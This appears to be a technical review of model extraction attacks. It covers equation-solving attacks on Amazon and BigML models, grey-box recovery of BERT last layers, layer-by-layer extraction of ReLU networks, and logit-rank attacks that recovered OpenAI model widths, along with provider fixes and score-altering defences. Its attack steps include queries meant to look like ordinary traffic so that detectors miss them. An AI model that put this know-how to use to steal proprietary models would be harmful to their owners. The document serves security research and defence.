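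Amazon's handling of missing inputs made the equations easier to solve. If a customer left out an input, the service set all of that input's binary features to zero. Complete queries cannot separate the weights of the seven day-of-week features from the bias, but a query without a day sets all seven features to zero. Once the attacker knows the bias, a query that specifies only the day gives an equation with one unknown, the weight for that day.

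| Data | Numeric inputs in bins | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (artificial) | yes | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Digits | no | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Iris (flowers) | yes | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Adult (income) | yes | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |

All four copies matched their originals on every tested input. The query counts include the search for bin boundaries, which is why the Circles model took 278 queries on Amazon. Without bins, the model has two features and takes three queries.

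The researchers used the extract-and-test method to work out how categorical inputs were encoded and how missing ones were handled, neither of which was documented. Their results also indicated that Amazon used softmax regression and BigML used one-vs-rest.

BigML let owners charge only for decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests and returns a fixed score for the group, or leaf, where the input ends up. Equation solving does not work on these trees because the score is not a smooth function of any weights, but the score can help identify the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues worked out the tests along each path by changing one feature at a time and watching for a different score. They recovered every path of a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries.

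### Faces and other training data

The largest model in the 2016 experiments recognised 40 people from photographs of 92 × 112 pixels. It was a softmax regression on the 10,304 pixel values, so it had 40 × 10,304 = 412,160 weights. The researchers left the 40 biases out of their count. They wanted a copy of the model so that they could reconstruct the faces in the training data.

Tramèr and colleagues describe what they collected as "an under-determined system with 41,216 equations", but they also give 41,216 as the number of online queries. Only the query count can be right. At their estimate of 70 milliseconds each, 41,216 queries take 48 minutes, which fits their statement that the queries would take under an hour. That is also about a twentieth of the 800,000 queries they give for reconstructing all 40 faces without a copy, which matches the twentyfold saving they report. Each answer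 contains 40 scores, so collecting 41,216 equations would take only about 1,030 queries and little more than a minute.

Each answer contains 39 independent numbers, which gives about 1.6 million equations, nearly four times the number of weights, so the system was not under-determined. With sufficiently precise scores, the log-ratio method would have needed only 10,305 queries. The copy was still approximate, with total variation distances of around 10⁻³, probably because the researchers stopped the search after 200 passes, which took ten hours.

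The copy was approximate, but the faces that the researchers reconstructed from it looked the same as those from the original model. Without a copy, each face takes about 20,600 queries and 24 minutes. Extracting the model first saves queries if an attacker wants at least three faces, but it takes ten hours of computing, so it saves time only if the attacker wants more than about 27.

Kernel logistic regression, a less common method, classifies an input by comparing it with training examples stored in the model. Tramèr and colleagues treated these examples as unknowns, along with the model's parameters. For a model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits, they solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns. Each query returned ten scores, so 50,000 equations correspond to 5,000 queries. Some of the recovered images clearly resembled the stored ones.

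### Small models, free choice of inputs and precise scores

The networks in these experiments had at most 2,225 unknowns. The small language model of Nie and colleagues has about 70,000 times as many weights in its last layer alone. The face model was much larger than the networks, but it had no hidden layer, so its loss was convex. Zhao and colleagues warn that the equations become harder to formulate and solve as networks get deeper. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent and similar methods need exponentially more queries as random networks get deeper. Trained networks are not random, so the proof does not settle how hard they are to copy. Still, recovering networks with one hidden layer is weak evidence that the method would work on networks with dozens of hidden layers.

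The attacker could also send any input. This suits regression models because the same weights apply to every input, so an attacker can learn them from random noise and use them on real data. In a deep network, noise may reveal very little. Lee and colleagues sent random images to a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits. The network assigned most of them to one class, and their copy learned to predict that class for everything. On Amazon, the attacker could also leave inputs out, but a service could refuse incomplete queries.

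Finally, Amazon gave scores to 16 significant digits, which was enough to show even a slight difference between two bins. But Tramèr and colleagues found that the attack on softmax models worked just as well with scores rounded to four or five decimal places.

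## Can the last layer of a deep network be recovered when the layers below it are known?

In a deep network, the equations for the last layer are linear only if the attacker knows the feature vector for each query. If the lower layers are public, the attacker can compute these vectors and solve the equations. Otherwise, the attacker can try to recover the lower layers first, which takes far more queries, and then solve for the last layer in the same way.

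### A public encoder with a private last layer

Many model owners train a new last layer on top of a public pre-trained network, called the encoder. If they leave the encoder unchanged ("frozen"), the last layer is the only private part of the model.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues call this the grey-box setting, because the attacker can see inside part of the model. Their attack has five steps:

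1. Collect more inputs than the encoder has features, and run them through a downloaded copy of the encoder to get their feature vectors.
2. Send the same inputs to the service and record the log-probabilities.
3. Subtract the first class's log-probability from each of the others, which gives the log-ratios.
4. Solve for the weight and bias differences by least squares.
5. Put the recovered layer on top of the public encoder.

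The core of the researchers' program is 20 lines long. They tested it on BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 features, and BERT-small, which has 4 layers and 512 features. In the SST-2 task, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In MNLI, it sorts pairs of sentences into three classes by how they are related. The researchers also attacked fine-tuned models, in which the owner has trained the encoder along with the last layer.

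| Task | Model | Encoder | Queries | Original's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | frozen | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2 | BERT-small | frozen | 513 | 70% | 100% |
| MNLI | BERT-base | frozen | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| MNLI | BERT-small | frozen | 1,024 | 45% | 100% |
| SST-2 | BERT-base | fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| SST-2 | BERT-small | fine-tuned | 1,821 | 87% | 79% |
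| MNLI | BERT-base | fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI | BERT-small | fine-tuned | 3,584 | 77% | 44% |

The paper's table gives 1,024 queries for BERT-base on MNLI with a frozen encoder and 1,536 for BERT-small. These numbers appear to be swapped, because the table describes both as twice the number of features and the text gives 1,536 for BERT-base.

With a frozen encoder, every copy predicted the same class as the original on all the test inputs. On SST-2 this took the theoretical minimum number of queries, which is one more than the number of features. The MNLI experiments used about twice the minimum, probably because of numerical error, since MNLI's third class does not raise the minimum.

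But the frozen models were poor classifiers. They scored 75% on SST-2, where guessing gives 50%, and 43% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33%. Few companies would sell models with such low accuracy. This may be partly because the training made only three passes over the data and used very small steps for a new layer. Frozen encoders can work well. In *Gecko*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a single private layer on a frozen public image network and reached 95.48% accuracy on Caltech101, a collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object.

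### Queries that look like ordinary use

Tramèr and colleagues sent random inputs, which a provider could notice. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues mostly sent sentences from the tasks' own test sets, which work as long as they are varied enough. These queries are harder to tell from ordinary use, since a service that classifies film reviews would receive 769 sentences from film reviews.

This makes the attack hard to detect. Some defences look for customers whose queries differ from normal traffic, and others give wrong answers to unusual inputs. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect their attack to evade both kinds, because neither the type nor the number of its queries stands out. The retraining attack they compare it with used 67,349 queries for SST-2.

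### When the owner has also trained the encoder

Fine-tuning raised BERT-base's accuracy from 75% to 91% on SST-2 and from 43% to 83% on MNLI, so an owner has good reason to do it. If the owner does, the attacker has only the public version of the encoder, whose feature vectors differ somewhat from the owner's.

The researchers varied the encoder's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves its weights. Agreement was 100% for a frozen encoder and fell as the rate increased. At the highest rate, which was also the rate for the last layer, agreement was 83% for BERT-base on SST-2 and 44% on MNLI. Once the attacker had sent twice as many queries as there were features, extra queries helped little.

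To see why, suppose the owner's encoder computes h for some input and the public encoder computes h + e. The attacker uses h + e in the equations, but the service's scores depend on h:

ln pᵢ − ln p₁ = (wᵢ − w₁)·(h + e) + (bᵢ − b₁) − (wᵢ − w₁)·e

The attacker cannot calculate the last term and has to leave it out. Least squares then adjusts the weights to make up for it.

For example, suppose a two-class model has one feature, a weight difference of 2 and no bias. For four inputs, the owner's encoder computes −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the log-ratios are −2, −2, 2 and 2. The public encoder computes −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the same inputs. The least-squares weight is the sum of the products of features and log-ratios, 8, divided by the sum of the squared features, 5, which gives 1.6 instead of 2.

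More queries of the same kind would give 1.6 again. Rounding errors in the scores partly cancel over many queries, but errors in the features make the estimated weight too small no matter how many queries the attacker sends.

A weight that is too small can change the predicted class. Suppose the model has a second, unrelated feature, also with weight 2, which fine-tuning left unchanged. The attacker recovers a weight of 1.6 for the first feature and 2 for the second. At the feature vector (1, −0.9), the original's log-ratio is 0.2 and the copy's is −0.2, so the two models predict different classes.

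The attack would lose no accuracy if fine-tuning only stretched, rotated or shifted the feature vectors, because the owner's features would still be a linear function of the public ones. The recovered weights would differ from the owner's, but the copy would give the same scores as the original. The attack loses accuracy only when fine-tuning changes the features in a way that no linear map can reproduce. This probably explains the poor result on MNLI. The frozen model reached only 43% accuracy on that task, so the public features were of little use and training had to change them a great deal.

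With a fine-tuned encoder, the choice of queries also matters more. When the researchers sent 1,536 queries to BERT-base fine-tuned on SST-2, real sentences produced a copy that agreed with the original on 81% of real sentences, while random strings produced one that agreed on 63%. The recovered layer is now an approximation, and it fits best on inputs similar to the queries. The researchers report that copies made from real sentences do about equally well on real and random inputs, but the copy of BERT-base for MNLI agreed with the original on 41% of real inputs and 21% of random ones.

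### Retraining the encoder before solving

An attacker can improve the feature vectors by training the public encoder to imitate the owner's. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues call this a hybrid attack. The attacker first runs a retraining attack, adjusting a copy of the public model until its scores resemble the service's. They then discard the copy's last layer, compute new feature vectors with its encoder, and solve for a new last layer using the answers already collected, so this step needs no further queries.

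They tried this on six language models and three tasks: SST-2, MNLI and the news classification task AG News. They took the queries from Wikipedia text and used a tenth as many as there were examples in the owner's training set, which came to between 6,734 and 39,270. Compared with retraining alone, the hybrid attack gave higher agreement in 14 of the 18 cases, the same in one and lower in three. The largest gain was four percentage points, from 65.4% to 69.4%, and the average was about 0.7 points.

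With twice as many queries as features, the hybrid attack did better than retraining in only six of the 18 cases. In the worst case, it lowered agreement from 91.7% to 81.9%. The researchers suggest that so few queries do not train the encoder well enough for the solve to help.

The same experiments suggest that retraining is a better choice than the plain linear solve once the owner has fine-tuned the encoder. With 1,536 queries, retraining gave a copy that agreed with a fine-tuned BERT-base on 91.6% of SST-2 inputs, while the plain solve reached 81% with the same number. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different queries and probably different targets. The researchers point out that the plain solve came within about ten percentage points of the published retraining attack on SST-2 with 1,821 queries instead of 67,349, but their own retraining test used only 1,536.

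### Recovering the lower layers first

If the lower layers are private too, an attacker may be able to recover them from the model's outputs, starting with the layer nearest the input. Jagielski and colleagues did this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assumed the service accepts any input and returns raw logits as 64-bit numbers.

The method works because a ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. In the toy mail filter from the first section, the first hidden unit subtracts the number of exclamation marks from the number of links, and the advertising logit equals that unit's output. The logit has a kink where the two counts are equal. If there are more exclamation marks than links, the unit is off and the logit stays at zero. If there are more links, the logit rises by 1 for each extra link and falls by 1 for each extra exclamation mark.

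The attacker finds kinks by moving along a straight line through the input space and watching for changes in slope. At each kink, the attacker measures how much the slope changes for each input. Here the changes are 1 and −1, so the unit's weights must be in the ratio 1 to −1. The unit's input is zero at the kink, which gives its bias.

The kink alone doesn't show on which side the unit is active. To find out, Jagielski and colleagues change one unit's input in each direction while keeping all the others at zero. The unit is inactive in the direction that leaves the output unchanged.

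The attacker can now compute the feature vector for any input, up to the scale of each unit. The scale doesn't matter, because solving for W adjusts the matching column to compensate.

The last layer can then be solved for by least squares, as long as every hidden unit is on in at least one query. Jagielski and colleagues reuse the answers from the search for kinks, so this step needs no extra queries.

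For networks of up to 50,000 parameters that recognise handwritten digits, the researchers' copies agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images. Copying the smallest networks, with about 12,500 parameters, took roughly 150,000 queries. In larger networks, about one in 10,000 slope measurements was wrong. A single wrong weight also makes the unit's bias wrong, which distorts the unit's output for every input and introduces errors into the recovered last layer. In the worst example, with 128 hidden units, agreement fell to 80%. The researchers then kept the recovered first-layer weights and used gradient descent to learn a correction to the biases and a new last layer, which raised agreement to 99.75%.

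Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the method to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They recover one layer, "peel off" that layer and attack the next, until only the final linear layer remains. Extracting one of their networks, which had 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and a single output, took about three million queries. Its last layer has only 129 unknowns, so nearly all the effort went into the layer below.

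Small errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. So they refined each recovered layer's weights before moving to the next, roughly doubling the number of correct bits. Their copy of the 128-unit network was never off by more than 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

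Even so, this approach long failed in practice beyond the third layer. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) identified two causes. The attacker often had too few independent equations for the weights of a deeper layer, and sometimes mistook kinks from later layers for kinks from the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. But these networks are very narrow, with only eight weights and a bias in the last layer, compared with 769 unknown differences for BERT-base on a two-class task.

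Most of these attacks use one output at a time. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, use all the raw outputs and find that kinks in the last hidden layer also reveal part of the last layer directly. When the toy filter's first unit switches on, the slopes of the three logits with respect to links change by 1, 0 and −1, which is the first column of W. In general the attacker recovers each column only up to an unknown factor, and Abad and colleagues say that recovering columns this way does not directly strengthen attacks on whole networks. Combining all the outputs did make the recovered lower-layer weights more accurate, particularly for models that compute in 32-bit precision.

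Layer-by-layer extraction is therefore no substitute for a public encoder. It needs very precise outputs, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov say it would work only on activation functions made of straight pieces. BERT's activation function is smooth. Researchers are working on this limit. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites a paper by Asselineau and colleagues on networks with non-linear activations, published at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026.

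### Private adapters on public models

Many owners now adapt a public model without retraining all of it. A popular method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a public weight matrix M and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B. A layer with input h then computes hM + hAB. The owner trains only A and B, which together are called an adapter.

Adapters usually sit in the lower layers, so the attacker no longer knows the feature vector exactly. The unknown entries of A and B also multiply each other, so the equations are not linear. Recent attacks on adapters therefore train a copy.

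In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tried to copy image classifiers that had been adapted with LoRA, using 10,000 queries for each. They had a language model describe pictures of each class and an image generator produce them. They measured success as the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. The best result was 96.60% when the attacker started from the same public model as the owner, and 76.09% when the attacker started from a different one. Knowing the right public model clearly helps, even when the attacker doesn't solve any equations. The paper's abstract is misleading on this point because it mentions the 96.60% together with attackers who use a different model.

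*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a less common situation, in which a company trains its adapter on another party's private data. A cryptographic protocol hides the data from the company but reveals some intermediate results to the data owner. The last layer of these models is public, and the adapter below it is private.

On SST-2, the data owner could copy the adapter from a single training step on 32 sentences. With a protocol that revealed the hidden representations, which are the outputs of the adapted layers, the copy agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. With a protocol that revealed only logits, agreement was 93.2%, little better than the 90.6% the data owner could reach by training a model alone. Adding 512 public sentences to the batch raised the 93.2% to 97.8%. The logit results are more relevant to ordinary prediction services, which don't return hidden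 representations, although these services usually return probabilities rather than logits.

### Where a linear solve still applies

Wei and colleagues built a system that is much closer to the original grey-box setting. The customer runs a frozen public encoder, encrypts the feature vector and sends it to the server. The server applies its private last layer to the encrypted vector, and the customer decrypts the result. Encryption hides the customer's input from the server, but the customer knows the feature vector and the logits (apart from their common shift), which are the quantities in the log-ratio equations.

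To make copying harder, Wei and colleagues use about 104,000 features from many levels of the encoder, instead of only those from its final level. They tested attackers who trained copies on 6,400 answers for Caltech101. Attackers who retrained the whole network got a copy with 85.71% accuracy, while those who kept the exact public encoder and trained only the last layer got 55.81%. Against an ordinary model with a classifier on the final level of the same network, the attacker's copy reached 93.11%.

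The low figure of 55.81% is weak evidence that the layer is safe. With 6,400 queries, the attacker has 6,400 equations for the 104,001 unknown differences of each class, so infinitely many layers fit the answers. About 104,001 sufficiently varied queries would determine the layer. At the 2.2 seconds per query that Wei and colleagues report for this task, collecting the answers would take less than three days. The system's encrypted arithmetic is approximate, and the resulting errors might prevent the attacker from solving the equations accurately. Wei and colleagues report only attacks that train a copy, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

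The extra features do increase the number of queries a linear solve needs. The final level of this image network has 2,048 features, so if the owner of the ordinary model left the encoder frozen, 2,049 precise answers would be enough to recover its last layer. The training attack used more than three times as many queries to make an imperfect copy.

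## What can be recovered when the layers below are unknown?

When the lower layers are private, the attacker gets scores for each query but never sees the feature vector h. No number of scores can then determine W, because for any invertible matrix G

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

For any invertible matrix G, a model with the last layer WG and the feature vectors G⁻¹h would give the same answers as the original. In the toy mail filter, for example, doubling one feature and halving the matching column of W changed no output. An attacker who knows nothing about h must also allow for matrices G that mix the features.

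But the choice of G doesn't change the number of features, called the model's width, or the set of logit vectors that the layer can produce. An attacker can find both if the model has enough classes.

### Counting the features

Leaving biases aside for now, a logit vector Wh is a sum of the columns of W, weighted by the entries of h. If there are n features, W has n columns, so every logit vector lies in the column space of W, which has at most n dimensions.

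Carlini and colleagues use this to find n. The attacker sends many prompts and stores the logit vectors as the columns of a matrix Q. Q equals WH, where the columns of H are the unknown feature vectors, so its rank is at most n. The rank reaches n if the columns of W are linearly independent and the queries produce n independent feature vectors.

Services return log-probabilities, so the attacker first subtracts the average from each answer to remove the common shift. As before, this amounts to choosing the layer whose rows sum to zero.

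A toy language model has four tokens and two features. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −2), which already average to zero. The attacker sees only the middle column of this table and calculates the last column from it.

| Hidden feature vector | Log-probabilities | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.88, −0.88, −1.88, −3.88 | 1, 1, 0, −2 |
| (1, −1) | −1.36, −3.36, −4.36, −0.36 | 1, −1, −2, 2 |
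| (2, 0) | −0.25, −2.25, −4.25, −2.25 | 2, 0, −2, 0 |

The third answer is the sum of the first two, so the three answers have rank 2. Further queries would also give linear combinations of the first two answers, and the attacker concludes that the model has two features.

The attacker can then use the first two answers as the columns of a recovered layer W̃, whose rows are (1, 1), (1, −1), (0, −2) and (−2, 2). W̃ equals WG, where the columns of G are the hidden feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The attacker doesn't know these vectors, so they can't recover W from W̃.

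Real answers contain rounding errors, so the last answer would not be exactly the sum of the others, and the rank would be 3. Attackers therefore use the singular value decomposition, which writes Q as UΣVᵀ. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, measure how far the answers spread along perpendicular directions. In the example they are 3.9, 2.9 and 0. If the service rounded the probabilities to two decimal places before taking logarithms, they would be about 4.2, 3.0 and 0.07, and the drop after the second value would still be clear. Carlini and colleagues look for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values and take the first n columns of UΣ as the recovered layer.

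A last layer with biases adds the same vector to every answer, which can raise the rank by one. Subtracting the average answer from each answer removes this vector. Carlini and colleagues also used this subtraction to learn how a model normalises its feature vectors. LayerNorm, a common method, confines them to a space with one dimension fewer, apart from a fixed offset, so the subtraction lowers the rank by one. With RMSNorm, the main alternative, the rank stays the same.

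### Why the model needs more classes than features

The count works only if the answers can vary in more dimensions than the features can fill. With c classes, subtracting the average leaves c − 1 dimensions, so c − 1 must be greater than n.

A ten-class image classifier with 512 features fails this test. Nine independent answers fill all nine available dimensions, and would do so whether the network had 9 features or 2,048. The column space is therefore the whole space, and knowing it gives no information about W. The toy mail filter, with three classes and two features, fails for the same reason. A classifier with 1,000 classes would pass with 512 features but not with 2,048.

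Language models have far more tokens in their vocabularies than features. The LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues cite have between 4,096 and 8,192 features and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000.

### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the attack on six open models, where they could check the result. For five of them, the count was within one or two of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, the count was about 757, although the true width is 768. Its feature vectors barely vary in the remaining directions, and that variation shows up only in 64-bit arithmetic. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model uses in practice.

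To check the weights, the researchers had to allow for the unknown G, so they used least squares to find the matrix that brought the recovered layer closest to the real one. After this alignment, the root-mean-square difference between the two layers was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 for the six models, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model.

The alignment uses the true weights, so it could in principle make a poor copy look accurate. For LLaMA 7B, however, it adjusts about 17 million numbers to fit 131 million weights, so aligning a random matrix in the same way would remove only about an eighth of the squared error.

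### Attacks on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then attacked five models the company was offering in January 2024. The reference-token method described earlier let them recover four logits per generated token from the top five log-probabilities.

They also found a way to get more logits from each query. They gave one token a large enough bias that the model kept repeating it, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias so that they stayed in the top five. Each repetition made the prompt one token longer, which produced a new feature vector and four more logits.

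| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the width is cheaper because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more tokens than there are features, instead of the whole vocabulary.

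OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage, two of the smaller GPT-3 models. After alignment, the root-mean-square errors were 0.0005 and 0.0007. According to the paper's abstract, recovering the layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000, but that figure applies only to the instruct version. The chat version would cost four times as much, probably in part because it adds about seven tokens of overhead to every query.

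Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full answers from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The service sometimes gave different answers to the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. The researchers used the gap between the two most likely tokens to tell which copy had produced each answer.

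The singular values for gpt-3.5-turbo dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but Finlayson and colleagues guessed a width of 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted answers would make the count too high. This guess is weak because it requires about 500 corrupted answers, and because the width of OpenAI's babbage-002 is 1,536, which is not a power of two. Carlini and colleagues agreed not to publish their figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, so there is no public number to check the guess against.

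### Narrowing G to a rotation

An attacker can learn more about G from how language models are built. Just before the last layer, a typical model rescales its feature vector to a fixed length. The feature vectors then lie on a sphere, and W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. If the attacker can work out the ellipsoid's shape, they can look for a matrix that turns it back into a sphere. Any two such matrices differ only by a rotation or reflection, so G is then known except for a rotation or reflection.

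Carlini and colleagues proved that outputs alone can determine the last layer only up to a rotation, because rotating all the feature vectors and adjusting every layer to match would leave the model's answers unchanged. They suggest a possible exception when weights are stored in only 4 or 8 bits, as they often are, because few rotations would turn the recovered numbers into values that such a format allows. But finding the right rotation is a very hard search problem in general.

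Fitting the ellipsoid is also much more expensive than finding the column space. Its equation has about n²/2 unknown coefficients, and each answer gives one linear equation in them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimated that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the queries would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a width of 4,650. For a model with 70 billion parameters, priced like GPT-4 Turbo, they would cost over $16 million.

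Solving the equations then takes time proportional to n⁶. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta accurately recovered the ellipsoid of a model with 64 features. They timed the fitting for up to 256 features and, by extrapolation, estimated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would require thousands of years of fitting on 64 processors. They warn that the extrapolation is rough, and a faster algorithm may exist. For now, an attacker can recover only a layer with an arbitrary G from a large model.

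### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its service after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' use of token biases and log-probabilities in the same query. At OpenAI, a bias no longer affected the returned log-probabilities. Anthropic had never let customers bias tokens, so its models were not vulnerable.

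This change makes the matrix Q hard to fill in, because without a bias the service returns only the most likely tokens, which differ from prompt to prompt. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full answers from a service without token biases. If customers can still bias tokens but get no log-probabilities, an attacker can recover the logits from the chosen tokens alone, though this takes more queries.

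Since then, log-probabilities have become harder to get, although the evidence is patchy. In October 2025, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a handful of models. They overlooked Google, which had announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on its Vertex AI platform that July, in Dong's post on its developer blog.

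Newer models from both companies seem to offer less:

- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that the available parameters depend on the model, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user says to expect the error message quoted earlier from any model in the GPT-5 series.
- **Google:** A user of Google's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports getting no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. Another thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer programming interface has no setting for them.

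The forum posts come from users and don't establish whether Google removed the feature deliberately. They also cover nothing after August 2026. Still, they are consistent with *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, in which Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) call access to token probabilities "increasingly rare" and presume that providers want to prevent attacks like these. Hiding the probabilities may not be enough, since the same paper shows that a full ranking of the tokens approximately reveals the column space.

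### What the recovered layer is worth

The last layer is a small part of a large language model. In LLaMA 65B it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The attacker also can't run it, because they have no lower layers that produce the feature vectors G⁻¹h. In the grey-box attack, the lower layers were a public encoder, and adding the recovered layer made a working copy. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. Finlayson and colleagues say a competitor could not use a model's width to improve their own model.

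The width helps a competitor estimate the model's size. Most known language models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more.

The column space is more useful to an attacker because it reduces the number of queries needed for each full answer. Once the attacker knows it, n well-chosen logits determine all the others. For a model with 4,096 features and a service that returns five scores per query, Finlayson and colleagues calculate that a full answer takes about 800 queries instead of 20,000. This would help someone who needs many full answers to train a copy. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses the same constraint to compress a model's answers, then reconstructs hidden prompts from them, which may be worth more to an attacker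 than the layer.

An attacker can also use the recovered layer to find tokens that the model never ranks first. If a token's row in W is a weighted average of other rows, its logit is the same average of their logits, so it can never be the highest. The same relationship holds among the rows of WG, so the attacker can find these tokens without knowing G.

Customers can use the column space to identify the model behind a service, because different models almost never share one. An auditor could use it to catch a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, though slight fine-tuning would hide the match. If a service's answers change after an update but its column space stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only the lower layers.

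### Why the attack stops at the last layer

The attack gives the attacker the transformed feature vector G⁻¹h for every prompt sent, but repeating it one layer down would require that layer to be linear, because the rank argument depends on linearity. The layers below contain nonlinear functions, and Carlini and colleagues say that even one of these breaks the attack.

A more basic obstacle may be that some weights never affect the output. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) demonstrates this on a toy model with 64 features. The inputs to the layer below the last one vary in only eight directions, so an attacker could not determine the weights that act on the other 56, however many queries they sent. These make up 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in that layer's first matrix. It is unclear how far this applies to real language models, because their inputs may vary in many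 more directions.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) looks beyond the last layer for structure rather than weights, and finds low-rank patterns in the logits for whole sequences of tokens. These patterns could help an attacker imitate longer outputs, but they don't identify the model's weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that recovering every parameter of a model with billions of parameters remains impractical.

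## How do defences that alter confidence scores work?

A provider can keep returning confidence scores but change them first. This adds an error term, e, to the attacker's equations for the last layer:

ln p̂ᵢ − ln p̂₁ = (wᵢ − w₁)·h + (bᵢ − b₁) + e

Here p̂ᵢ is the score that the service returns for class i. If e averages to zero over many queries, the attacker can remove most of it by sending more queries. If the attacker can work out how the provider changed the scores, they may be able to undo the change. The provider can't make e very large, because honest customers receive the same scores.

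### Rounding

Suppose the service rounds the scores in the earlier three-class example to two decimal places. The attacker receives 0.30, 0.49 and 0.22 at h = (0, 0), then 0.17, 0.76 and 0.08 at (1, 0), and 0.14, 0.09 and 0.77 at (0, 1). Solving the equations with these scores gives slightly wrong weights. The last column adds a fourth query, at (1, 1).

| Weight difference | True value | Three queries | Four queries |
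|---|---|---|---|
| class 2, first feature | 1 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| class 2, second feature | −1 | −0.93 | −0.97 |
| class 3, first feature | −0.5 | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| class 3, second feature | 2 | 2.01 | 1.98 |

Rounding to two decimals, like rounding to four, causes the largest errors in the logarithms of the smallest scores. It can shift the logarithm of a score near 0.08 by about 0.06, but that of a score near 0.76 by less than 0.01.

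Combining the fourth query with the others by least squares reduces the largest error from 0.07 to 0.03, although two of the estimates get slightly worse. Sending the same input again would not help, since the service would return the same rounded scores.

Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack that Tramèr and colleagues ran on softmax models. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but even with two decimals it did far better than their best attack using only labels. Rounding did more damage to the attack on classification trees, which uses the score to identify a leaf, because different leaves can have the same rounded score. For most of these trees, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to weaken the attack severely.

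Rounding may protect deep networks better than it protects regression models, because deep networks often give one class nearly all the probability. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, examined a network that sorts small pictures into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 data set. On half the pictures, its top score was above 0.99999. Rounding such an answer to four decimals leaves a one and nine zeros, so the attacker can't compute log-ratios. The attacker would need inputs with less certain answers, but the top two scores were within a factor of 2.7 of each other on only 2.4% of the pictures.

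### Random noise

In *Caliber*, the service adds independent, normally distributed noise to every logit before applying softmax. The noise averages to zero, so an attacker can reduce it by sending the same input several times and averaging the answers. Averaging M answers divides the variance of the noise by M. The paper proves that no other way of combining the answers has a smaller worst-case error.

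In one test on an image classifier with 100 classes, added noise lowered the classifier's accuracy from 64% to about 47%. Copies trained on its noisy answers reached 50.0% with one query per picture, 56.9% with four, and 60.4% with sixteen. The last result is almost the same as the 60.5% reached by a copy trained on clean scores.

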